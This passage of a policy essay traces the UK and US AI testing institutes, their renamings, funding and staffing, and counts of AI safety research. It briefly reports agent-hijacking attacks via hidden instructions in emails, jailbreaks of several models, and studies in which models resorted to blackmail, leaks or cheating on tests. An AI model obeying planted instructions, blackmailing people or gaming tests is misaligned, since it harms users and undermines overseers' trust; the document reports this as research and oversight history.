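|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyber-attacks | Yes | Yes | Regular tests of new models, including Mythos Preview |
| Loss of control | Yes | Not among his examples | Research on alignment, control and autonomy; a warning to the prime minister |
| Misinformation and persuasion | Yes | Not among his examples | A large study of political persuasion |
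| Bias | Yes | Ruled out as a focus | Not among its listed research areas |

The persuasion study came out in *Science* in December 2025, ten months after the renaming. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain each discussed political questions with one of 19 language models, and the researchers measured how much their opinions changed. Methods that made a model more persuasive tended to make it less accurate. The study concerns democratic debate at least as much as national security, which suggests that the institute had not narrowed its work to crime.

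Loss of control has become more prominent since the renaming. On 29 November 2026, the institute's directors wrote in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", but stressed that they were highly uncertain. They also warned that current safety methods had "significant limitations", The Straits Times reported in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day, and Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

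The argument the prime minister read to Parliament was much the same as one the Singularity Institute had been making on its website twenty years earlier. He also set out four principles for an international agreement: human control at every level, openness about risks, independent checks (possibly inside the labs), and AI for the public good. Burnham said the leading labs themselves had told him that intervention was needed.

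Most of the research continued under a new minister and a new name, with much the same staff. Kyle was therefore largely right about the institute's work, but not about its stated remit, which had included bias. Dropping bias probably took away little research time, since it had been a minor part of AISI's work, although an early account of the institute's findings, published in February 2024, did discuss racial bias in image generators. The loss of access may matter more, because AISI can examine models before their release and the bodies that Kyle expected to deal with bias usually cannot. If nobody else gets that access, research on bias in unreleased models could easily become "undone science".

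The new name was an easy way to make safety research acceptable to governments that disliked the word "safety". But it couldn't protect AISI's access in September 2026, when the White House said it wanted to secure American systems before sharing new models with partners. The name may even have made the problem slightly worse, because if governments think of AI models as a matter of national security, each has a reason to examine them before its allies do.

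### The Alignment Project

AISI also funds research outside the government. Its Alignment Project, launched in July 2025, received more than 800 applications and awarded its first 60 grants in February 2026 to teams in eight countries. The fund holds £27 million, and the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* gives the range of grants as £50,000 to £1 million. Recipients can also get computing power and advice from AISI's researchers. Few universities could offer a computer scientist or a psychologist all of this for work on alignment.

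The project's 16 backers include the Canadian and Australian governments, several charities and investment funds, and four companies: OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. For this project, AISI was taking money from two companies whose models it tests, OpenAI and Anthropic.

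AISI's alignment team wrote the list of research areas that applicants responded to, and an advisory board of outside experts leads the project. Its seven members include Bengio; Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research; and Sydney Levine of Google DeepMind, which is not among the funders. The government introduced another member, Zico Kolter, as a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, but he had also been on OpenAI's board since 2024 and chaired the committee there that can halt a release. That role puts him in a good position to advise on safety, but it also ties him to the project's largest known corporate donor, and the announcement should have mentioned it.

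Some features of the project help protect it from its funders' influence. No single company pays for most of it, the money goes to researchers outside AISI rather than to the people who test models, and a public body pools the contributions before anyone spends them. The factory audits in Gujarat used a common fund for the same reason. But neither the project's website nor the government's announcement describes a rule that keeps funders out of the selection or requires board members to withdraw when they have a conflict of interest. Such rules may exist, but applicants and the public can't rely on them without seeing them.

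The companies have little reason to distort most of this research. They need methods for making models behave as intended, and Mia Glaese, who leads this work at OpenAI, said it would complement the company's own. They have less reason to pay for studies of how a government could verify a halt to training, or for an attempt to prove that a method they all use cannot be made safe. Outsiders would struggle to tell if the project avoided such topics, because they can read about the 60 winning proposals but not the more than 740 that failed.

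A voluntary fund also depends on its backers' continued support. In February 2026 the government promised a second round for that summer, but according to a later update on the project's website, AISI was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that AISI should avoid becoming a research funder because its technical staff are its scarcest asset and nobody else can do their testing. Their warning is sensible, but somebody has to judge alignment proposals, and Coefficient has had trouble finding enough people to do it. Coefficient gave Irving's Resolution more than four times as much as the first round gave to all 60 projects combined.

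### Ten institutes and a network

Other governments soon copied the British institute, often with its help. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar organisations in ten other countries, including France and Japan. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments agreed to link them, and their network first met in San Francisco that November. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China signed the declaration at Bletchley but is not a member of the network.

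The network began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In late 2025, after Britain and the United States had both dropped "safety" from their institutes' names, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Canada and Singapore kept the word in their institutes' names. The new name doesn't specify the purpose of the measurement, which suits members that have quite different politics but can agree on how to measure a model.

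The network's work is now mostly about methods. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a meeting in Seoul that July and the network's first guide to good practice, written mainly for outside evaluators. The guide covers how to choose a test, get the best performance out of a model, and make results comparable. Results can be hard to compare because test conditions affect performance. On AISI's simulated network, models got further when they could use more tokens, so two institutes could test the same model with different token limits and honestly disagree about whether it was dangerous.

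Individual members have taken up related questions. Singapore's institute has written about testing a complete product, including its tools and filters, not just the model inside it. Canada's wants evaluators to be as open as possible about their methods but to withhold details that would help someone build a weapon. France's advises an institute with little time or money to first ask which decision a test should inform and what result would change that decision.

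These are useful habits for evaluators, but the network gives its members no right of access to models. Most members have no frontier company and, like Britain, depend on developers abroad. Burnham hopes to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to get agreement on his four principles, which include independent checks. Membership of the network had not secured such checks for Britain. In September 2026, two months after the Seoul meeting, one member's government asked developers to withhold their new models from another member's institute.

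## The US AI Safety Institute and its successors: a testing body under political control

The American member of that network began the same week as its British counterpart. President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, and two days later, during the Bletchley summit, his government announced the US AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Department placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which maintains the country's units of measurement and writes technical standards that companies mostly follow by choice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American companies, so American officials have legal powers over them that British ministers lack. Those officials also control the institute and have renamed it twice. It lost two directors between April and July 2026.

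| | AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | November 2023 to June 2025 | June 2025 to autumn 2026 | Since autumn 2026 |
| Remit | Tests and guidelines for safe AI | Tests for national security risks; comparison with Chinese models; opposition to foreign regulation | Almost the same |
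| Money | Up to $10 million in 2024 | $10 million for 2026, plus a $10 million loan over two years | $10 million a year |
| Agreements | Anthropic and OpenAI | The same two, then Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Voluntary ones with developers and evaluators |
| Published work | Joint tests with Britain; research on hijacked agents | Reports on Chinese models | A chemistry test, released by a partner company |

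### The first eighteen months

Elizabeth Kelly, one of Biden's economic advisers, became the institute's first director in February 2024. NIST formed a consortium of nearly 300 organisations to help develop guidelines, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025). In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the institute access to their major new models before and after release. The agreements did not provide for public reports on the tests and left out the other frontier companies, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out. Before the end of the year, the institute and its British counterpart nevertheless published results from joint tests of a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1.

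In January 2025 the institute's staff reported on agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email, and the agent obeys them. Against an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best existing attack worked 11% of the time, compared with 81% for the best attack the testers developed for this model. A developer that tried only the existing attacks would have thought its agent fairly safe. When the testers tried each task 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every task had had a 57% chance of success on each attempt, almost all of them would have succeeded at least once in 25 attempts, so the agent must have resisted some attacks nearly every time.

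In the institute's most contested decision, the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, appointed Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, as its head of AI safety in April 2024. A month earlier, VentureBeat had reported, citing anonymous sources, that some NIST staff were threatening to resign if he was hired. They feared his links to effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity, and complained that Raimondo was rushing the appointment without the usual process.

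NIST's reputation depends on people believing that its scientists don't care how a measurement comes out. Christiano had said publicly in 2023 that he saw a 10–20% chance of AI taking over, with many or most people dead, so staff could reasonably wonder whether he would judge the evidence impartially. But nearly everyone who had tested a frontier model by 2024 came from a developer or from the same small circle as Christiano, so a more neutral candidate would probably have known less. The complaint about process is harder to answer, because hiring rules exist partly to stop political leaders from rushing through a well-connected candidate, however good. No resignations over the appointment became public. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July 2026 that Christiano still held the post.

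### Safety leaves the name

The institute survived Donald Trump's revocation of Biden's order in January 2025, but the new administration left it out of the Paris summit that February. In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had sent consortium members a new agreement, in which it dropped any mention of AI safety, responsible AI or fairness and asked them to help reduce "ideological bias".

In late May, officials planned to rename the institute the Center for AI Safety and Leadership. A draft press release gave it largely the same responsibilities as before, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). On 3 June the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, instead announced the name Center for AI Standards and Innovation. MeriTalk quoted his promise that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". The institute had never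 had the power to limit anyone. A week before the announcement, Lutnick had told an audience that people wanted somewhere to find out whether a model was safe, but that "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

The centre's new remit was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation". The second task is awkward for a testing body, because a foreign government that wants to regulate an American model could well base its case on the centre's results.

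The listed risks did not include loss of control, which the British institute kept studying after it too was renamed. The remit mentions covert, malicious behaviour only in the systems of America's adversaries, so its wording doesn't cover an American model that schemes against its developer. The staff have worked on related problems anyway, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* features their research on models that cheat in tests.

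The centre's best-known report of 2025 evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. When testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting past a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. The testers also found that DeepSeek's models repeated more of the Chinese Communist Party's misleading claims. The comparison was useful to businesses choosing a model, and it also suited the US government, which wanted them to choose American ones.

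### Four days in April

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to direct the centre, but he held the post for only four days. Burns had led OpenAI's experiment in which a weak model supervised GPT-4, and had then worked at Anthropic.

The official explanation came through a conservative news site. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction while he was still completing the entry formalities. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that officials had asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. The government was then in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models.

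The two versions are compatible because the official one gives no reason. Burns's career was public knowledge, and the department presumably found it acceptable when it chose him, so a late objection from the White House is the likelier explanation. Christiano, who had been one of Anthropic's first trustees, stayed, perhaps because the White House was concerned only about the most visible post.

The centre will struggle to find directors who have trained or tested a frontier model if candidates are ruled out for having worked at a company that has quarrelled with the government. The episode could also affect test results, because a director whose predecessor lost the job over ties to Anthropic may hesitate to approve a favourable report on Anthropic's models.

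Burns's replacement was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let the centre test their models before and after release. The three companies agreed to supply versions with few or no guardrails. The 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI had also been renegotiated, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Later that month, the department removed the section about the new agreements from its website and didn't say why, Transformer reported.

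### The order and the halt in publication

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that assigned much of the centre's work to other agencies. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency were to develop a classified way of measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the NSA would decide which models were dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". Companies could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it. The order ruled out compulsory licensing. NIST, the centre's parent, was only one of the bodies the three lead agencies had to consult.

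A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarised the story. The centre was to keep testing models for the government. The officials worried that criminals could use models like Anthropic's Mythos for cyber-attacks or biological weapons. Others in the administration thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing.

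Some secrecy is sensible. A report that explains exactly how a model broke into a network would help attackers, and the most revealing tests may depend on classified knowledge of real weaknesses. But this doesn't justify stopping every report. In April the British institute had published its evaluation of Mythos Preview without including instructions for an attack. A pause in publishing also hides results that are merely embarrassing, and outsiders can't tell those from the dangerous ones.

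### Nineteen days offline

On 9 June, the day of the Journal's report, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos with extra safeguards. Two days later Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, an Anthropic investor, called the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and warned him that users could jailbreak Mythos and Fable. Axios' *They screwed us* reported that the administration had threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, over access to Mythos for a foreign company that the White House linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

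On 12 June, at Trump's direction, Lutnick called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to say that a letter imposing export controls was coming. Governments normally use such controls to keep goods like advanced chips out of foreign hands. This time the controls blocked foreign nationals from using the models, Semafor reported, and Anthropic took the models offline for everyone. Amodei read the letter, realised what it would mean in practice, and called Lutnick back that night. Lutnick told him that this effect was the goal.

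Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* describes the next three weeks, largely from a US official's account. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had already resolved the problem and was fine-tuning further changes. The centre and the NSA tested the changes and said they were not good enough, so Anthropic made more. The agency heads then approved the result one by one, and the models returned on 1 July.

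If this account is right, government testers had never had so much influence over a commercial model. When METR or the British institute finds a weakness, the developer decides whether to fix it before release. In this case the models were already off the market, and each day of repairs meant another day without sales. The testers' leverage came from the export controls, which a different part of the Commerce Department runs. Lutnick and Trump could have lifted the controls whatever the testers said, or kept them in place after the testers were satisfied.

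Transformer reports a much smaller role for the centre. Fall's office seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but Transformer found little sign that the results affected the decision to impose the controls. Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, then pressed the Commerce Department to help Anthropic restore access. Both accounts can be true if the testers influenced the repairs but not that decision. Both sources may be biased. The official had an interest in making a political quarrel look like a technical review. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, which has long paid for work to strengthen AI testing.

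Perfect resistance to jailbreaks may be impossible, so someone had to decide how much was enough, but nobody has published the threshold that the centre and the NSA used. Cybersecurity experts wrote to the administration that other leading models had the same weakness, yet only Anthropic's went offline. Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved Fable's release, while an administration official said the company had known about the danger and gone ahead. One person familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the answer might be a change of attitude, after which "everyone feels safe, secure and happy".

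The episode also changed what "voluntary" meant in practice under the order, which was ten days old when the models went offline. The White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to users the government had approved, and OpenAI put the release on hold. The order didn't require OpenAI to wait, but OpenAI's managers had just watched a competitor lose its best products overnight. The government had great power over releases that summer, and the centre had some part in using it. But according to Transformer, the developers credited the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities, and the American centre with none, in their safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable.

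### A second resignation and questions from Congress

Reports did not stop altogether in June. On 17 July the centre released NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), about a Chinese model that anyone can download. The testers compared models on a scale like the one that ranks chess players:

odds of solving a task = odds for the reference model × 10^(difference in points / 400)

If the reference model solves half the tasks, its odds are 1 to 1. A model rated 400 points higher then has odds of 10 to 1 and should solve about 91% of them. On this scale, GLM-5.2 was roughly as capable as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In cyber skills it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. GLM-5.2's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop software attacks, and anyone who runs the model on their own computers can remove them.

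Later in July the centre and the British institute published a joint assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, so the halt did not cover everything, at least that summer. Chinese models were easier to write about because the centre can download and test them without an agreement, and has no partner to offend by publishing. The public could read the government's findings on the weaknesses of GLM-5.2, but not on those of the American models that far more Americans use.

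On 20 July the Commerce Department confirmed that Fall was leaving after three months. An official says in Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* that the appointment was always meant to be temporary. The department's announcement in April named Fall as the next director and praised his scientific leadership, but did not describe the appointment as temporary. Arvind Raman, who had been sworn in as director of NIST three weeks earlier, also became the centre's acting director. The department expected to name a permanent successor within weeks.

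Members of both parties objected to the halt. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the White House on 26 June to let the centre publish its research as far as possible. He argued that its findings helped researchers outside government and warned businesses about unsafe Chinese models. Khanna (2026), the leading Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August to ask why two directors had gone, why the agreements had disappeared from the website, and why officials had blocked the centre's reports. He also complained that the centre no longer published its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although it was supposed to publish such evaluations where appropriate under Trump's AI Action Plan.

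Both men defended the centre mainly as a way to help the US compete with China, and neither letter mentioned that an American model might escape human control. In Frickel and Gross's terms, this is framing, and it was probably wise with this administration. But a centre that wins support by finding fault with Chinese models has less reason to look as hard for faults in American ones.

### Closer to the White House

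In September Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. By late October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its published tasks hardly changed, except that "SI" replaced "AI". The researchers who started the movement had used "superintelligence" for a machine that might end human control, but the government now uses the word for any AI product.

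The centre's first contribution under the new name was a chemistry test published by Scale AI, a private company that builds tests for AI models. Scale had signed a research agreement with the institute in February 2025, and the government chose the subject, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Earlier tests had used openly harmful requests, but this one has 600 questions whose answers could help both honest chemists and poisoners. The roughly 30 leading models that Scale tested answered about half the questions correctly, and the best got about 67% right. Even when a model recognised that a question could be dangerous, it usually answered. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

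This finding is valuable, and it reached the public while the centre's own reports on models were restricted. But Meta, which trains its own models, had bought 49% of Scale in June 2025. If the centre can't publish, the public has to rely more on partners with their own interests.

On 8 November the Associated Press reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026), relied on two former officials who spoke anonymously. The AP also reported that the centre still had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

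Critics told the Associated Press they worried that officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. No one has identified a finding that officials altered, but there is evidence that they interfered in other ways, by removing a director, apparently because of his former employer, and by restricting publication. An informal arrangement makes later interference harder to trace, because no written rule determines who may see a draft or ask for changes. Officials could just as easily press for findings that hurt a company. Anthropic has been on bad terms with the White House for much of 2026, and would have reason to doubt an unfavourable report from testers who answer to the White House.

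Others argued that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Events in June support the point about prominence. People with access to Trump made the important decisions, and the centre, several layers down in the Commerce Department, had little part in them. Even an independent tester's results are of no use if they never reach the person deciding. The argument about money looks weaker. FedScoop reported that the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, had told Congress in January that the centre would benefit from more resources, but its annual allocation was still $10 million in November.

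Both readings could be right, since the centre could gain influence over decisions while losing the public's trust. Similarly, a company's own safety team may be well placed to stop a release but struggle to reassure outsiders. Publication would do the most to reconcile influence with trust. If the centre released a summary soon after sending its results to the White House, officials would find it much harder to alter a finding unnoticed.

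### What the law protects

The centre exists because the Commerce Department chose to set it up and keep it. Congress funds it, which shows some support, and its career staff have ordinary civil service protections. But in the summer of 2026 no statute defined its tasks. It could not require a company to hand over a model, and neither companies nor other agencies were legally required to act on its findings. Its director had no protected term, and the centre had no guaranteed right to publish.

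The centre's budget also limits what it can do. The Associated Press put its $10 million at about an eighth of the British institute's budget, whereas Transformer wrote that the British institute had almost six times as much as the centre. The estimates differ mainly because Transformer also counted half of a two-year government loan, which brings the centre's money for the year to about $15 million. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, considers even this too little for the tasks the administration has given the centre.

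In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for its *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), which would establish the centre in law and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call (2026). Some members wanted more, but a procedural rule kept them from exceeding that amount. The bill also calls for a study of whether the centre should leave NIST. A separate draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million and have the centre license the organisations that audit frontier models. Developers would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations.

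Some lawmakers have discussed moving the centre to the Energy, State or Defense Department, because the Commerce Department's main purpose is economic growth. The Energy Department has supercomputers and long experience handling dangerous secrets. Moving the centre there might protect it from commercial pressure but could make publication less likely, since such departments classify far more of their work.

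A law establishing the centre would prevent a commerce secretary acting alone from closing it. It would not necessarily protect the director's job or keep the centre's reports public, and a fixed term may protect a director less than it seems to. In August 2025 Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, who had a four-year term, hours after the bureau published weak employment figures. The bureau still released its next monthly report on the announced date, and investors and journalists would have noticed at once if it had not. The centre's reports on AI models have no such timetable, so officials could pause them in June without anyone missing a particular report.

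## What publication and staffing data show about the change in agenda

The history of one charity, company or government centre can explain why particular researchers changed their questions, but it can't show whether the whole field changed. Scott Frickel hoped that counts of journal articles, sorted by topic, would help show this. Several people have since counted the staff and papers in AI risk research. Their results differ widely, mostly because they define the field differently.

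### How many people work on AI risk

Stephen McAleese estimated that about 400 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2022, 300 of them on technical research and the rest on policy, governance and advocacy. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) he put the total at about 1,100, with 600 in technical research and 500 in other work. He lists organisations, looks at each one's staff page, LinkedIn profiles and recent output, and then makes what he calls an "intuitive guess". Sorted by employer, the 604 technical staff on his 2025 list divide like this:

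| Employer | Technical staff | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta | 90 | 15% |
| Universities | 131 | 22% |
| Government bodies | 51 | 8% |
| Nonprofits, start-ups and others | 332 | 55% |

These figures almost certainly undercount safety researchers at frontier companies. McAleese put OpenAI's team at 15 people and Google DeepMind's at 30, but a reader replied that Google DeepMind's team already had more than 40. As they stand, the figures place only about one in seven technical safety researchers at frontier companies, which would make it odd to say that the field had moved into industry.

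Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, roughly estimated how many people work full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, she found about 373, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees, and about 200 of the 373 were at OpenAI. If her total replaces McAleese's for these companies, their share of technical staff rises from 15% to 42%. Mentat complained that the column doesn't define "safety", and Olson's figure may include people who build filters for current products, whom McAleese would leave out. Both counts could be right if one covers people who study future systems and the other covers everyone with "safety" in their job description.

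McAleese's figures for early years are too high because he assumes that each organisation has always had its present number of staff. For example, he counts 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in 2010, the year it was founded. For 2015, his method gives about 50 people in the whole field, but a reader who was around at the time remembered at most 30. His growth rate of 21% a year for technical staff therefore looks too low. His two separate estimates, three years apart, imply 26%.

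Even those two estimates cover slightly different groups of people. After readers commented on the earlier one, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, McAleese went through the recent authors on a specialist forum and added about 80 independent researchers, academics and trainees. The 2025 list has no entry for this group. It also omits computer scientists who work on making models harder to trick but whose departments never mention AI safety, and there seem to be a great many of them.

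### Newcomers at the big conferences

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* covers every paper accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three of the leading machine learning conferences. A language model classified 2,328 of the 55,794 papers as AI safety, based on their titles and abstracts. The number of safety papers rose from nine in 2019 (0.3% of accepted papers) to 999 in 2026 (8.3%), before that year's NeurIPS had taken place.

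Most of the growth came from outside the movement. In 2019, five of the nine papers had a link to a safety organisation or funder that the compilers tracked, compared with 150 of the 954 papers they could check in 2026. Google DeepMind researchers wrote or co-wrote 107 of the safety papers over the whole period, OpenAI researchers 74 and Anthropic researchers 51. Together, these papers make up at most about a tenth of the total, though the compilers think they missed around 10% of affiliations.

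This is an impressive success by Frickel and Gross's definition, which includes gaining followers. Hundreds of researchers now work on the movement's topics without its funding, and many have probably never attended one of its workshops. Their work also limits how much any one employer or donor can change the agenda. However, accepted papers are a poor measure of company research, much of which appears only on company websites, and they don't show which papers other researchers read.

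### Five companies and six universities

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared research from companies and universities. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies were Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the universities were Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford and the University of Washington. Most of the papers came from OpenAlex, an open database of research. OpenAlex contains nothing by Anthropic, so they also took papers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites.

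The search for safety and reliability research had two stages. The first kept any paper with a word such as "safety", "bias", "control", "testing" or "evaluation" in its title or abstract, which was about half of all the papers. An OpenAI language model then screened these for relevance and rejected most. This left 1,178 papers, 795 from universities and 383 from companies. A language model also assigned each paper to one of eight topics.

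A paper with four authors, two of them from OpenAI, counts as half a paper for OpenAI and gives it half the citations. The main results, adjusted in this way, are as follows:

| | Five companies | Six universities |
|---|---|---|
| Papers on generative AI | 1,527 | 3,578 |
| Citations | 119,845 | 78,858 |
| Citations per paper | 78 | 22 |
| Share of papers on safety and reliability | 16% | 12% |
| Share of papers on high-risk uses and effects | 4% | 6% |

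The companies published less than half as many papers but received about 50% more citations. In safety and reliability, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the universities. The difference remained when Strauss and colleagues compared papers on the same subject, with company papers having about 4.5 times the odds of reaching the most-cited 1%.

Some of this advantage arises because anyone who uses a company's model is likely to cite the paper that describes it, whatever the quality of the research or its influence on other people's questions. A single paper can also change the totals substantially. The study notes that its data seemed to omit OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations. That is equal to nearly three quarters of the 17,709 citations counted for all of OpenAI's papers. Including the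 paper would have made the companies' lead even larger.

The study's most important finding is that company safety research increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing, which mostly happen before a model's release. Research on ethics and bias came almost entirely from universities. A search for work on what happens after release used words connected with medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, copyright and a few other subjects. It matched only 67 company papers and 217 university papers, none of which dealt with addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

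That search was narrow, because it counted a paper as medical if it mentioned hospitals, clinicians or health insurance, but not if it mentioned only patients. The companies also published less than the universities on only some of the subjects on the list. Of every 1,000 company papers, about five were on misinformation and six on medicine, compared with 15 on each at the universities. Each group produced about four per 1,000 on persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour. The companies produced 16 per 1,000 on factual and coding errors, compared with eight at the universities, presumably because customers complain about errors.

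### What three companies published up to 2024

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) covers a smaller set of papers and sorts them more finely. It identifies 80 papers on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, so it is now a historical record. Delaney, Guest and Williams read the titles and abstracts themselves and used a language model only to check their sorting.

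Conference papers provide a rough comparison, although the years differ and the categories match only approximately.

| Topic | Three companies, 2022–2024 | Conference papers, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback and oversight | 39% | 27% |
| Interpretability (how models work internally) | 24% | 28% |
| Resistance to attacks and unusual inputs | 13% | 25% |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 11% | 2% |
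| Interactions between AI systems | 0% | 2% |
| Models deliberately trained to misbehave | 1% | 0.2% |
| Control of models that may be hostile | 0% | 0.4% |

The two columns are more alike than one would expect if commercial pressure had determined the first. The same three topics dominate both, and the topics at the bottom are rare in both, even though the great majority of conference authors didn't work for these companies. Dangerous-capability tests are the main exception. Companies need them to decide on releases, and they may not be of much interest at conferences.

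An organization can have a zero in such a table even if it did the work. DeepMind had a team on game theory and interactions between AI systems, but the search missed its papers for reasons such as a first author at another institution or a title like "Melting Pot 2.0" that contained none of the search terms.

Delaney and colleagues also asked which research the companies had reasons to do, based on whether it would improve their reputation, help them comply with regulation, or make their models more useful. Human feedback does well on all three because it makes a chatbot less offensive and more helpful. Studying deception by training a model to deceive people does badly because the public might misunderstand the work, regulators might act on it, and a court might later treat it as proof that the company knew of the danger.

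From this they predicted that companies would be slow to take up three topics: deliberately misbehaving models, interactions between AI systems, and designs meant to be safe from the start. The first prediction failed. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026), a dataset of 323 events in the field's history, records a series of Anthropic studies on misbehaving models, including one in June 2025 in which 16 models were put under pressure and resorted to blackmail or leaks. Anthropic later also experimented with a model that learned to cheat on real coding tasks. The prediction had come with a caveat that Anthropic might continue this work against its incentives, and the analysis behind it had deliberately left out the values of the companies' staff. Those values are a likely reason the prediction failed. Anthropic's studies are some of the better evidence that safety researchers inside a company can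 pick questions that the company has commercial reasons to avoid.

### When the definition decides the answer

In Strauss and colleagues' search, the share of generative AI papers counted as safety research was about half after the first stage and 12% after the second. Their count included research on bias, which *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* assigns to a separate, parallel track. ETO's *How we define AI safety* uses a much broader definition, which includes any research on making AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions" in real conditions with few side effects and would therefore cover a good deal of ordinary engineering.

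Suppose a company and a university each publish 100 papers, and 16 of the company's and 12 of the university's count as safety research under the definition Strauss and colleagues used. The rest of the breakdown is invented.

| Kind of paper | Company | University |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and dangerous capabilities | 10 | 4 |
| Errors in ordinary use | 5 | 3 |
| Bias | 1 | 5 |
| Performance on unfamiliar data | 20 | 40 |
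| Everything else | 64 | 48 |

Whether the company or the university in this table does more safety research depends on what counts as safety. Someone worried about catastrophe would count only the first row, where the company has two and a half times as many papers as the university. Adding errors and bias narrows the company's lead to 16 papers to 12. Under a definition as broad as ETO's, which also includes performance on unfamiliar data, the university leads by 52 to 36. On bias alone, the university leads by five to one.

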